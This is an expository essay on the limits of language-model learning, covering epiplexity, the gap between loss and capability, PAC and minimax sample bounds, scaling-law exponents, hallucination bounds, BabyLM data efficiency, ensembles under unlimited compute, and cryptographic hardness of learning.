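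In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) redefine information for observers with limited computing time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimizes its own length in bits plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. The length of this program is the epiplexity, which measures how much structure such an observer can learn. The expected length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to that observer.

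A pseudorandom number generator shows why time-bounded entropy and epiplexity need to be separated. It can turn a secret 256-bit seed into a billion binary digits, so the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. An observer without the seed, or the time to try every possible seed, can do no better than treat each digit as a coin toss. The time-bounded entropy is therefore close to a billion bits, while the epiplexity is tiny because a very short program can describe the digits as fair coin tosses. Ordinary text has a lower time-bounded entropy for its length and much more structure to learn.

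A language model's loss floor depends on how much computation it can spend on each prediction. With a fixed compute budget, the lowest achievable loss may be well above the true entropy, and it can fall when the budget grows. A fitted E doesn't show how much of the remaining loss comes from true randomness and how much comes from structure that would take too much computation to work out. That structure matters for efficiency because a better algorithm could work out some of it within the same budget.

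Finzi, Wilson and colleagues also show that a predictor may have to learn a more complicated program than the one that produced the data. The rules of a simple simulated world might fit on one page, but an observer without enough time to run them directly can predict the world better by learning which shapes recur, how they move and what happens when they collide. There can therefore still be a lot to learn from a source with low entropy.

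### From a floor on loss to a ceiling on ability

Even if developers found the floor and came close to it, the last small reductions in loss might matter more than the large early ones. Suppose a certain kind of reasoning helps with only one token in 100,000, and a model that learns it cuts its loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average loss falls by 0.00004, which is too small to show up on either company's curve. A model could acquire hundreds of such rare skills while its average loss barely moved. But a small reduction could just as well come from memorizing phone numbers or the habits of particular programmers, and the average doesn't show which of these happened. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

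Ability can also rise when the loss doesn't change. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and can teach it to reason at length before replying. The published losses don't cover this stage. Kaplan compares those losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from 机器之心's account.

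| Model | Loss on the developer's own test | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in loss, and GPT-4.5 scored below o3 despite predicting text better. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. As an extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have an infinite loss on normal text but could still be extremely capable.

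Loss can also improve without a matching gain in measured ability. When OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in 2026, its models' scores on ability indices stayed on their earlier trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this happened because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens when they work on a problem. If METR is right, a model with better pretraining may not show the full benefit in its score until its developers also teach it to make good use of long answers.

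In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), Ivanov tried to measure how quickly ability rises when loss stays the same. The study covers 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each model's base version, before reinforcement learning, on text from after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Ivanov then used a linear formula to predict each finished model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so the gains at fixed loss were 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

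The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts. This weakens Ord's objection that a code test is misleading, but OpenAI's own curve could still be distorted, since none of the 19 models were OpenAI's closed ones. Ivanov is also unsure whether the 52% would apply to the leading closed models. Developers of open models can train on answers from stronger closed ones, so some of the improvement at fixed loss may come from copying abilities that the closed models needed a lower loss to reach. The study also can't show how long such gains would last if loss stopped falling everywhere, because base models kept improving throughout the 18 months it covers.

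## How many examples must any learner see?

Entropy limits how well a model can predict text, but not how quickly the model can approach that limit. Mathematicians have proved minimum numbers of examples for many learning tasks, and some are enormous. Neural networks regularly learn from far fewer examples because the proofs cover the hardest data that a task allows, and real data are easier. One bound applies directly to language models and concerns facts that can't be inferred from anything else, such as birthdays.

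### Probably approximately correct learning

Suppose a program must learn to tell spam from ordinary email, using randomly chosen, correctly labeled messages. It may not find a perfect rule, because the examples may lack some rare kind of spam, and a very unlucky sample could mislead it completely. The standard definition of success, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, allows for both problems. A learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rule has an error rate of at most ε on new messages. It must achieve this for every true rule in a given family and every possible distribution of messages. The sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that makes this possible.

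The number of examples any learner must see depends on how flexible the family of rules is. A family shatters a set of points if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them. Suppose each rule divides a sheet of paper with a straight line and labels everything on one side as spam. Such rules can produce all eight labellings of three points that form a triangle, but they can't produce all 16 labellings of four points, wherever the points are placed. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set that a family shatters, so it is three for lines on a sheet of paper. For rules that compare a weighted sum of k measurements with a threshold, it is k + 1.

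Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (1989) that a PAC learner needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples, where V is the VC dimension of the family of rules being learned and ε is the allowed error rate. The bound holds when ε is at most 1/8 and δ, the allowed probability of exceeding that error rate, is at most 1/100. For example, rules that compare a weighted sum of 1,000 measurements with a threshold have a VC dimension of 1,001, so learning one to an error rate of 1% requires at least 3,125 examples.

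The proof constructs a distribution on which every learner does badly for at least one rule. It uses 1,001 points that the family shatters, with a probability of 92% on one point and the other 8% divided equally among 1,000 rare points. Only about 250 of the 3,125 examples will be rare points, so at least about three quarters of the rare points never appear in the data. Because the family contains a rule for every labelling, the labels of the points the learner has seen reveal nothing about the labels of the others. The learner gets about half of the unseen points wrong, which makes its error rate about 3%. Extra computing power can't help, because the missing labels aren't in the data.

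For decades, the best known methods needed more examples than the lower bounds by a factor that grew with log(1/ε). Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, closed the gap with a learner that trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. It needs at most a constant times (V + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, which matches the known lower bounds except for the constant. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, then proved that bagging, a simpler and widely taught voting method from 1996, also comes within a constant factor of the lower bounds in this setting.

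The bound assumes that labelled examples arrive at random. A learner that can choose which examples to have labelled may need far fewer labels. Suppose the true rule is a single cut-off on a scale. With 500 random labelled examples, a learner can get the error below 1% with 99% confidence. It could instead sort 500 unlabelled examples and find the cut-off among them by repeated halving, which takes only nine labels.

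### The curse of dimensionality

In other tasks the answer is a number, such as the price of a house, and a natural assumption is that similar inputs have similar answers. Stone worked out how much this assumption helps in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression* (1982). If the unknown function has d input variables and is smooth enough to be differentiable s times, the squared error after n noisy examples shrinks at best as

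n^(−2s/(2s+d))

This is the minimax rate, the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for the hardest function of that kind.

If s = 2 and the target squared error is 0.1, then, ignoring constant factors, a learner needs 0.1^(−14/4), or about 3,000, examples with ten variables and 0.1^(−104/4), or 10²⁶, with 100 variables. Halving the error would take 11 times as many examples with ten variables and 67 million times as many with 100.

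The number of examples needed grows so quickly because a space with many dimensions has so many separate regions. Dividing each variable into a low and a high range gives 1,024 combinations for ten variables and about 10³⁰ for 100, and a learner can infer little from smoothness about a combination that is far from every example. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. According to *Robust nonparametric regression based on deep ReLU neural networks* (2023), neural networks can match Stone's rate, but they still suffer from the curse without further assumptions about the function.

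A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the formula gives 10⁷⁶⁹ examples. Yet networks learn to classify such photographs quite well from 50,000 of them.

### Why networks need fewer examples

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that networks can represent too wide a range of rules for a small VC dimension to explain how well they classify new examples. They trained a network with about 1.65 million parameters on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. It classified every training image correctly, along with 89% of new ones. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the network again with the same settings. It still learned every training label, but its accuracy on new images fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing.

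Zhang and colleagues showed that a network could memorize random labels for 50,000 images. A network that flexible has no guarantee of accuracy on new images under PAC theory, however well it fits the old ones. Yet when they trained on the true labels and switched off two standard techniques that discourage memorization, accuracy on new images fell only to about 86%. They suggest that the training procedure favours some solutions over others. For example, in simple linear models it ends at a solution with small coefficients, even though many others fit the data equally well.

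None of this contradicts the lower bound, which requires only that every learner do badly on some data, such as data with random labels. The worst case can also change as the number of examples, n, grows. In the proof above, a smaller ε makes the rare points rarer, so there are always enough points that the learner hasn't seen. Bousquet (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, studies the case where the distribution stays fixed as n grows. For each family of rules, the error then falls at one of only three rates: exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly.

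Photographs are easier to learn from than the worst case partly because they fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Most grids of random pixels look like static, whereas real scenes vary in a limited number of ways, such as camera angle and lighting. The number of independent ways in which data can vary is called its intrinsic dimension. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports that images with thousands of pixels can be described with orders of magnitude fewer variables, and that the number of examples a network needs closely tracks the intrinsic dimension. If the 3,072 numbers in a small photograph varied in only 20 independent ways, Stone's formula would give a million examples instead of 10⁷⁶⁹.

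Many real functions are also compositions of simple steps. Suppose a function of 100 variables combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) proves that deep networks can approximate such functions at a rate that depends only on the hardest step. Each step here has at most two inputs, so the formula gives about 30 examples, times a constant that grows with the number of steps, instead of 10²⁶.

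Older statistical methods could use such structure only if a statistician specified it in advance. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that networks can adapt to structure nobody has specified. However, the guarantees usually assume that training finds the network that best fits the data, and in practice it may not.

### Where the exponents come from

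Intrinsic dimension might also determine how fast the loss falls in a scaling law. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, picture the data as a smooth surface with d dimensions. A network with N parameters divides this surface into about N regions, each about N^(−1/d) wide, and fits a flat piece to each one. The gap between a flat piece and a smooth curve shrinks as the square of the width, and the loss above the floor shrinks as the square of the gap, so it should fall as N^(−4/d). This exponent is for parameters rather than examples, but when d is large it is almost the same as Stone's, which is 4/(4+d) for s = 2.

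The prediction worked well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks whose dimension they could set. It worked less well for GPT-type language models, whose measured dimension of at least 90 implies an exponent of at most 0.044. The actual exponent was 0.076. This is consistent with the theory, since the loss can fall faster if the data have extra structure, but dimension alone doesn't explain how quickly language models improve.

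Text consists of separate items, a few of them common and most of them rare, and this alone can produce a power law. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner that only memorizes, so it fails on every item it hasn't seen before. If item i has probability θᵢ, the learner's expected error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the probability that item i comes next multiplied by the probability that it appeared in none of the n examples. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(1+a)) for some constant a. The error then falls as n^(−a/(1+a)). Halving it takes four times as many examples if a is 1, and about 2,000 times as many if a is 0.1. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, since real networks can handle items they have never seen.

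Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the exponent for actual text from two of its properties. First, they found that the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). A correlation estimated from P tokens has a random error of about P^(−1/2), so a learner can detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). Second, a longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the token's entropy given the previous n tokens approaches a floor as n^(−γ). If a learner makes good use of all the context within the distance it can detect, its loss above this floor should therefore fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

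For a collection of simple children's stories, γ was 0.325 and β was 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Small transformers trained from scratch improved at about these rates, even though Cagnetta and colleagues had not fitted the predictions to the models' learning curves. At these exponents, halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and 136 times as much for Wikipedia.

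The agreement is impressive, but the test isn't completely independent of the networks, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of trained models. Nobody can count every possible context directly. Several model designs did give similar values. The distances tested reached only a few tens of tokens, while current models can use contexts of more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that the exponent may be a fundamental limit on language models, but they note that convolutional networks do better than the formula predicts on some artificial data, because they are designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs.

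Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data hardly affect the exponent. They trace it to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the predictions become more confident, each correction during training becomes smaller, and for almost any text the loss above the floor eventually falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. The two published estimates of Chinchilla's data exponent, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to one third. On this view, the number of training steps limits current models more than the amount of text does, and a different training method might have a better exponent. The two theories may describe different conditions, since Cagnetta and colleagues gave their models ample computation and limited text, whereas Liu and Gore consider training runs that use each token about once.

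All these exponents for text come from learners that predict tokens. In *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) prove that a different kind of learner can need exponentially fewer examples, at least in an artificial language. An L-level tree of hidden symbols generates each sentence in this language. A symbol can expand into any of m groups of symbols on the level below, and the lowest level is the visible tokens. The learner must discover which groups are synonyms, meaning that they come from the same hidden symbol.

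Synonyms occur in the same surroundings, so a learner can recognize them by what they help to predict. But every random expansion between a group and the token it helps to predict weakens the evidence and multiplies the number of examples needed by m. A token predictor therefore needs about v·m^(L+1) examples to work out the whole tree, where v is the number of symbols on each level. A learner can instead predict the hidden symbols it has already worked out. Each prediction then spans the same short distance in the tree, so about v·m³ examples are enough for any number of levels, apart from logarithmic factors. With ten symbols, eight expansions and five levels, this means about 5,000 examples instead of 2.6 million.

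Real language has no such regular tree, so the saving may be much smaller in practice. But the result shows that other learners need not be limited to the rate at which today's models learn from text.

### Facts that a learner has to see

A learner that only memorizes is a poor model of how anyone learns grammar, but no learner can do much better on arbitrary facts. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

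The probability that the next item is one that hasn't appeared before is called the missing mass, and it is the sum in Hutter's analysis. Alan Turing found that the fraction of examples whose item appears only once is a good estimate of it, a method I. J. Good published in 1953. Item i appears exactly once among n examples with probability nθᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^(n−1), so the expected fraction is Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)^(n−1), which is almost identical to the missing mass when n is large.

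Suppose a training text states people's birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source would be about people whose birthday the text never gave. A learner could only guess those birthdays, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain some hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They consider a base model, which has had only pretraining, and questions whose answers follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

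error rate ≥ r − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − c

where r is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples and c is the model's miscalibration. A model is well calibrated, roughly speaking, if the answers it rates as likely are as common in its own output as in the training text. Pretraining tends to make c small, because correcting a mismatch of this kind would lower the loss.

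In the birthday example, r is 0.2, W is 364 and N is 10⁸, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient algorithm can keep the error rate to about 20%, so nobody could raise the bound much. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contains an earlier form of the bound and describes an algorithm that memorizes every fact in the training data and mixes in random unseen claims at a suitable rate.

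A model can avoid these errors by giving up calibration and answering "I don't know" whenever it hasn't seen the fact. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, and partly blame their persistence on tests that give no credit for abstaining. But abstaining doesn't supply the missing birthdays, and no improvement in the learning algorithm would let the model infer them.

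More text reduces the missing mass, but often slowly. Hutter found that more than half of the distinct words in the first 20,469 words of one book appeared only once. If facts followed Zipf's law with a equal to 0.1, ten times as much text would remove only about 19% of the missing mass. Choosing better text would help much more. Web pages repeat Einstein's birthday many times before they mention an obscure person's, whereas a register lists each person's once. Even with such a register, a million unrelated facts require at least a million statements, and a million are enough only if the learner can store a fact after a single reading.

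In real text, the proof applies only to facts that are truly arbitrary. A learner might guess someone's nationality from their surname more accurately than it could guess their birthday. Nobody has proved a comparable minimum for grammar, arithmetic or reasoning, which a learner with the right inductive bias might learn from a few examples. The PAC and minimax bounds cover families of problems that include much harder cases than human language, and the exponents describe how particular kinds of network learn. These results therefore don't settle whether a learner could acquire those skills from a tiny fraction of the text that today's models use.

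## Can models learn from as little data as people do?

Children learn grammar from far less language than today's models do. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train models on trillions. In small experiments, new training methods have reached the same loss as standard methods with a fifth to a thirteenth of the text, but they use far more computation. These savings are also small compared with the gap between models and children, which is a factor of tens of thousands.

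### Counting the words

Researchers use sample recordings to estimate how many words children hear, and their estimates differ. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses an estimate of 13,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would hear 19 million words in the first four years and about 62 million by age 13. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses an older estimate of 30,000 a day, or 142 million by age 13. The usual figure of 100 million lies between these two totals, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million.

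The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training models on little text, calculate that Chinchilla was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. Later models were trained on more. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, was trained on about nine trillion tokens, and *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* calculates that a person would need some 820,000 years to hear that much. At 1.3 tokens per word, Llama's training text is about 70,000 times what a child hears by 13. If the child's total could be off by a factor of two, the ratio is between 35,000 and 140,000.

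### What the ratio leaves out

Children learn from more than words. A child who hears "cup" can usually see the cup, pick it up, drop it and watch how people react. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing a model's tokens with a person's words may be misleading for this reason.

Attempts to give models some of this extra input haven't helped so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry in BabyLM's track for text with images beat the organisers' own baseline models. They also report that no model that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best models that learned from text alone. This is weak evidence that sight and conversation don't matter, because few teams entered and captioned pictures are a poor substitute for what a child sees and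 hears.

Models also learn things that children don't, such as how to write programs in a dozen languages and answer questions about both tax law and organic chemistry. Much of this knowledge consists of arbitrary facts, which any learner has to see at least once. A fairer comparison would look only at what children do learn, such as the grammar of their own language. For these skills, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, and still do worse than people on many tests.

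### The BabyLM challenge

The BabyLM competition began in 2023 and limits each model's training text to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The organisers supply a collection of conversations, speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams can use other text. Since 2025, a model may go through its text only about ten times.

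The contest's main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences like "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90%, and their combined answers score 96%. Children reach roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

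Careful training on little text can thus beat ordinary training on a lot of it, at least on this test. *Reading Without a Reader* reports that an ordinary model with 410 million parameters scored 80.5% after about 230 billion words, some 2,300 times GPT-BERT's limit. The comparison isn't controlled, because GPT-BERT also learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and models trained that way tend to do better on BLiMP. But Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, also found that some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, though the entries did worse than both Llama and people on a set of language comprehension tasks.

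These small models still fail to learn some grammar. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A learner that moves whichever "is" comes first gets "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) found that networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children favoured forming questions by word order, an error that children very rarely make. More text doesn't seem to fix this quickly. Bazin and colleagues report that models did about as badly at forming questions after 50 million words as after 10 million.

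The models' knowledge of the world is even weaker. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the highest score on a test of elementary world knowledge in the 2026 contest's 100-million-word track was 59.5%, where guessing gives 50%.

The top model on the public 10-million-word leaderboard in September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 42.25 for it, against 41.80 for the best model from another team. The score averages nine measures on different scales, including how well a model predicts people's reading times, so it isn't a percentage of human ability. The ten leading models the paper lists scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP, compared with 81% for GPT-BERT in 2024. The limit on rereading may explain part of the drop. In 2024, before the limit,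 teams that used more computation tended to get better results, but Charpentier and colleagues found little such relationship in the text-only tracks a year later.

### Why children speed up

Children get better at learning words as they grow. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured this change with repeated vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children.

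In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If every hearing of a word counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would double when age doubled. The fitted values were between 10.6 and 13.3, so the odds rise at least 1,500-fold when age doubles. Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found κ values of about 1.

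Part of the difference may come from children's brains maturing, which lets them process speech faster and remember more. Children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Frank's evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment, and parents' reports partly measure how well a child can speak. Even so, the evidence suggests much of a child's efficiency develops during learning.

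Large language models develop something similar, since they can learn a new word or pattern from a few examples in their input. But Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding that the network components responsible for this appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, or roughly 20 to 40 times the words a child hears by age 13.

### Fixed data and unlimited computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with only 200 million tokens of web text but no limit on computation. The obvious method is to train a bigger model and repeat the text more times. This helps at first, but eventually the model fits the training text too closely and its loss on new text rises. The lowest loss they reached this way was 3.75.

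They got further with much stronger regularization, which means discouraging a model from memorizing its training text. Their method was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With each model tuned in this way, the loss fell steadily with size, following

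L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. According to this formula, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

Kim and colleagues got below a loss of 3.43 with an ensemble. They trained several models separately on the same text, each with a different random start and order of examples, and averaged their outputs. Three models of 300 million parameters were enough. A likely reason is that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful clues in the data, while separately trained networks tend to rely on different ones. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 if both the number of models and their size grew without limit.

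A modest improvement in loss can save a lot of data. The fitted curves for this text level off at a loss of about 1.9, so lowering the loss from 3.75 to 3.17 reduces the excess above that floor from 1.85 to 1.27. In ordinary training, the excess falls slowly, roughly as the number of tokens to the power −0.235. Ordinary training would therefore need (1.85/1.27)^(1/0.235), or about five times as much text, to match the ensemble. Kim and colleagues report a figure of 5.17.

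The estimated fivefold reduction in data depends on extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. The fivefold estimate held in tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but Llama 3.2 3B was trained on more than 5,000 times that amount.

Every model in an ensemble has to run for each prediction, but distillation removes most of that computation. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of this and the original text. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model without distillation, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distilling a single model into a new one of the same size also produced a model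 that did better than the original.

The methods also worked when an existing model was trained further on mathematics. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for standard training on the full 73 billion. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. However, about half the ensemble's improvement over standard training on the same 4 billion tokens came from choosing better settings for a single model.

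The NanoGPT Slowrun contest gives everyone the same 100 million tokens of training data and sets no limit on computation. In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from those tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Later work in the same setting raised this tenfold gain in data efficiency to about thirteenfold by training each new model partly to imitate the one before it.

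### Trading data for compute

These savings in data require a great deal of computation. If each of Kim and colleagues' five largest models went through the text 16 times, as their rule of thumb for ensembles implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla rule, a single model trained on the same 200 million tokens should have ten million parameters, and training it would take about 10¹⁶ FLOP. The small model would predict much worse, but training it would take about four orders of magnitude less computation.

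So a limit on one resource isn't a limit on both. A developer with plenty of web text can save compute by using each token once, while one with little text can train larger models on it repeatedly. The ensembles' tenfold saving in data is therefore not a tenfold saving in compute.

The trade also has limits. With 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues' best method would not get below a loss of 3.17 however much compute it used, well above the floor of 1.9. Another method may do better, since the limit of 3.43 for single models looked just as firm until ensembles passed it. For arbitrary facts, though, the limit holds for any method.

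### Is the human figure a fair target?

A child's brain learns a language from about 100 million words or fewer, so a physical system can learn from that little data. Today's models are trained on far more, but this is weak evidence that machines can't match children, because developers had plenty of web text and mostly tried to save compute. When researchers tried to save data instead, fairly simple changes made models five to 13 times more data-efficient. That is about one order of magnitude, out of a gap of four or five for a model like Llama.

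The opposing argument is that children, unlike a model with random parameters, don't start from nothing. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars. Since children reliably arrive at the right one, he concluded that they must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. If so, learning from the 100 million words is only the last stage of a process that evolution began, and a model without those constraints may need far more words.

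The BabyLM results are consistent with this view, since small models fail on the kinds of sentence that Chomsky's followers use as examples. But Bazin and colleagues caution that the results neither refute Chomsky nor show that inborn grammar is necessary. They also found that models learned about as much grammar from encyclopedia articles as from speech to children. Children may therefore have different inductive biases from models, or learn from something in speech that transcripts don't capture.

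People inherit structure that helps them learn, so the amount of data they need is a poor guide to how much a learner needs if it starts with random parameters. But developers don't have to start every model with random parameters. If they found out which assumptions make language easy for children to learn, they could build them into a model's design. A model could also learn such assumptions from a very large collection of text, and developers could use distillation to transfer them to later models, which would then need much less new data. The large collection would still count towards the total data used, but developers would have to train on it only once.

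## Which learnable things take too long to compute?

A learner can have all the examples it needs and still fail, because finding the rule in them would take too much computation. For instance, a thousand noisy examples can determine some simple rules that no known method could find in a reasonable time. Gradient training, the method behind current language models, has trouble with a wider range of rules. Most proofs of such limits depend on unproved assumptions from cryptography, and a few of those assumptions came into doubt in the autumn of 2026.

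### A rule hidden in ten bits

Suppose each example is a random string of 100 bits with a label. Only ten of the bits matter, and the label is 1 if an odd number of those ten are 1. Computer scientists call this rule a sparse parity, and the learner has to find out which ten bits it uses.

There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose a set of ten bits from 100. A wrong set gives the right label half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining sets. Since 2⁴⁴ is just above the number of possible sets, about 44 examples are enough to identify the hidden one. With ten more, the chance that any wrong set still fits is about one in a thousand.

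The learner can treat each example as an equation in 100 unknowns, where each unknown is 1 if the corresponding bit belongs to the hidden set and 0 if it doesn't. Gaussian elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves about 110 such equations in roughly a million steps. This takes more examples than the minimum but far less computation than trying every set.

Now suppose one label in ten is wrong. Elimination adds equations together to cancel unknowns, and a sum of 50 equations is correct only if an even number of their labels are wrong. The probability of this is (1 + 0.8⁵⁰)/2, or 50.0007%, so the method's answers are barely better than coin tosses. Yet 200 examples would still be enough to identify the true set, because it would agree with about 180 of the labels, and the best-matching wrong set with only about 150.

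A modern chip could try all 1.7 × 10¹³ sets within minutes. If the rule uses 50 bits out of 1,000, a thousand noisy examples are still enough to identify the right set, but there are about 10⁸⁵ sets to try. Faster methods exist, but they all take far too long at this size. A learner can't approach the answer gradually either, because predictions from 49 of the 50 correct bits are no better than coin tosses.

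### Hiding a cipher in a network

Cryptographers want rules that nobody can learn, so a secure cipher is an example of a hard learning problem. In 1984 Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions, assuming that some simpler functions are hard to reverse. A pseudorandom function turns an input and a secret key into an output that nobody without the key can distinguish from coin tosses in a reasonable time. If an efficient learner could predict new outputs from old ones, anyone could tell the outputs from coin tosses by checking its predictions, which contradicts the definition. So no efficient learner can exist, even though about 128 one-bit outputs contain enough information to determine a 128-bit key.

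Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used a similar argument in 1989 to show that much simpler rules are hard to learn. Anyone can encrypt messages with the public key of the RSA cipher, so a learner can make its own examples by encrypting random messages and pairing each result with one bit of the original message. Predicting that bit for new encrypted messages amounts to breaking RSA. But with the secret key, a small logical formula or a shallow network of threshold units can calculate the bit if the input also lists certain powers of the encrypted message. A method that could learn every such formula or network would therefore break RSA, whatever form its answer took.

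Later researchers looked for the simplest modern network that can hide a cipher. They mostly studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. In 2021 Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved that networks with three hidden layers (layers between the input and output) are hard to learn even from random inputs and exact labels. Their proof assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer random-looking one, and each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

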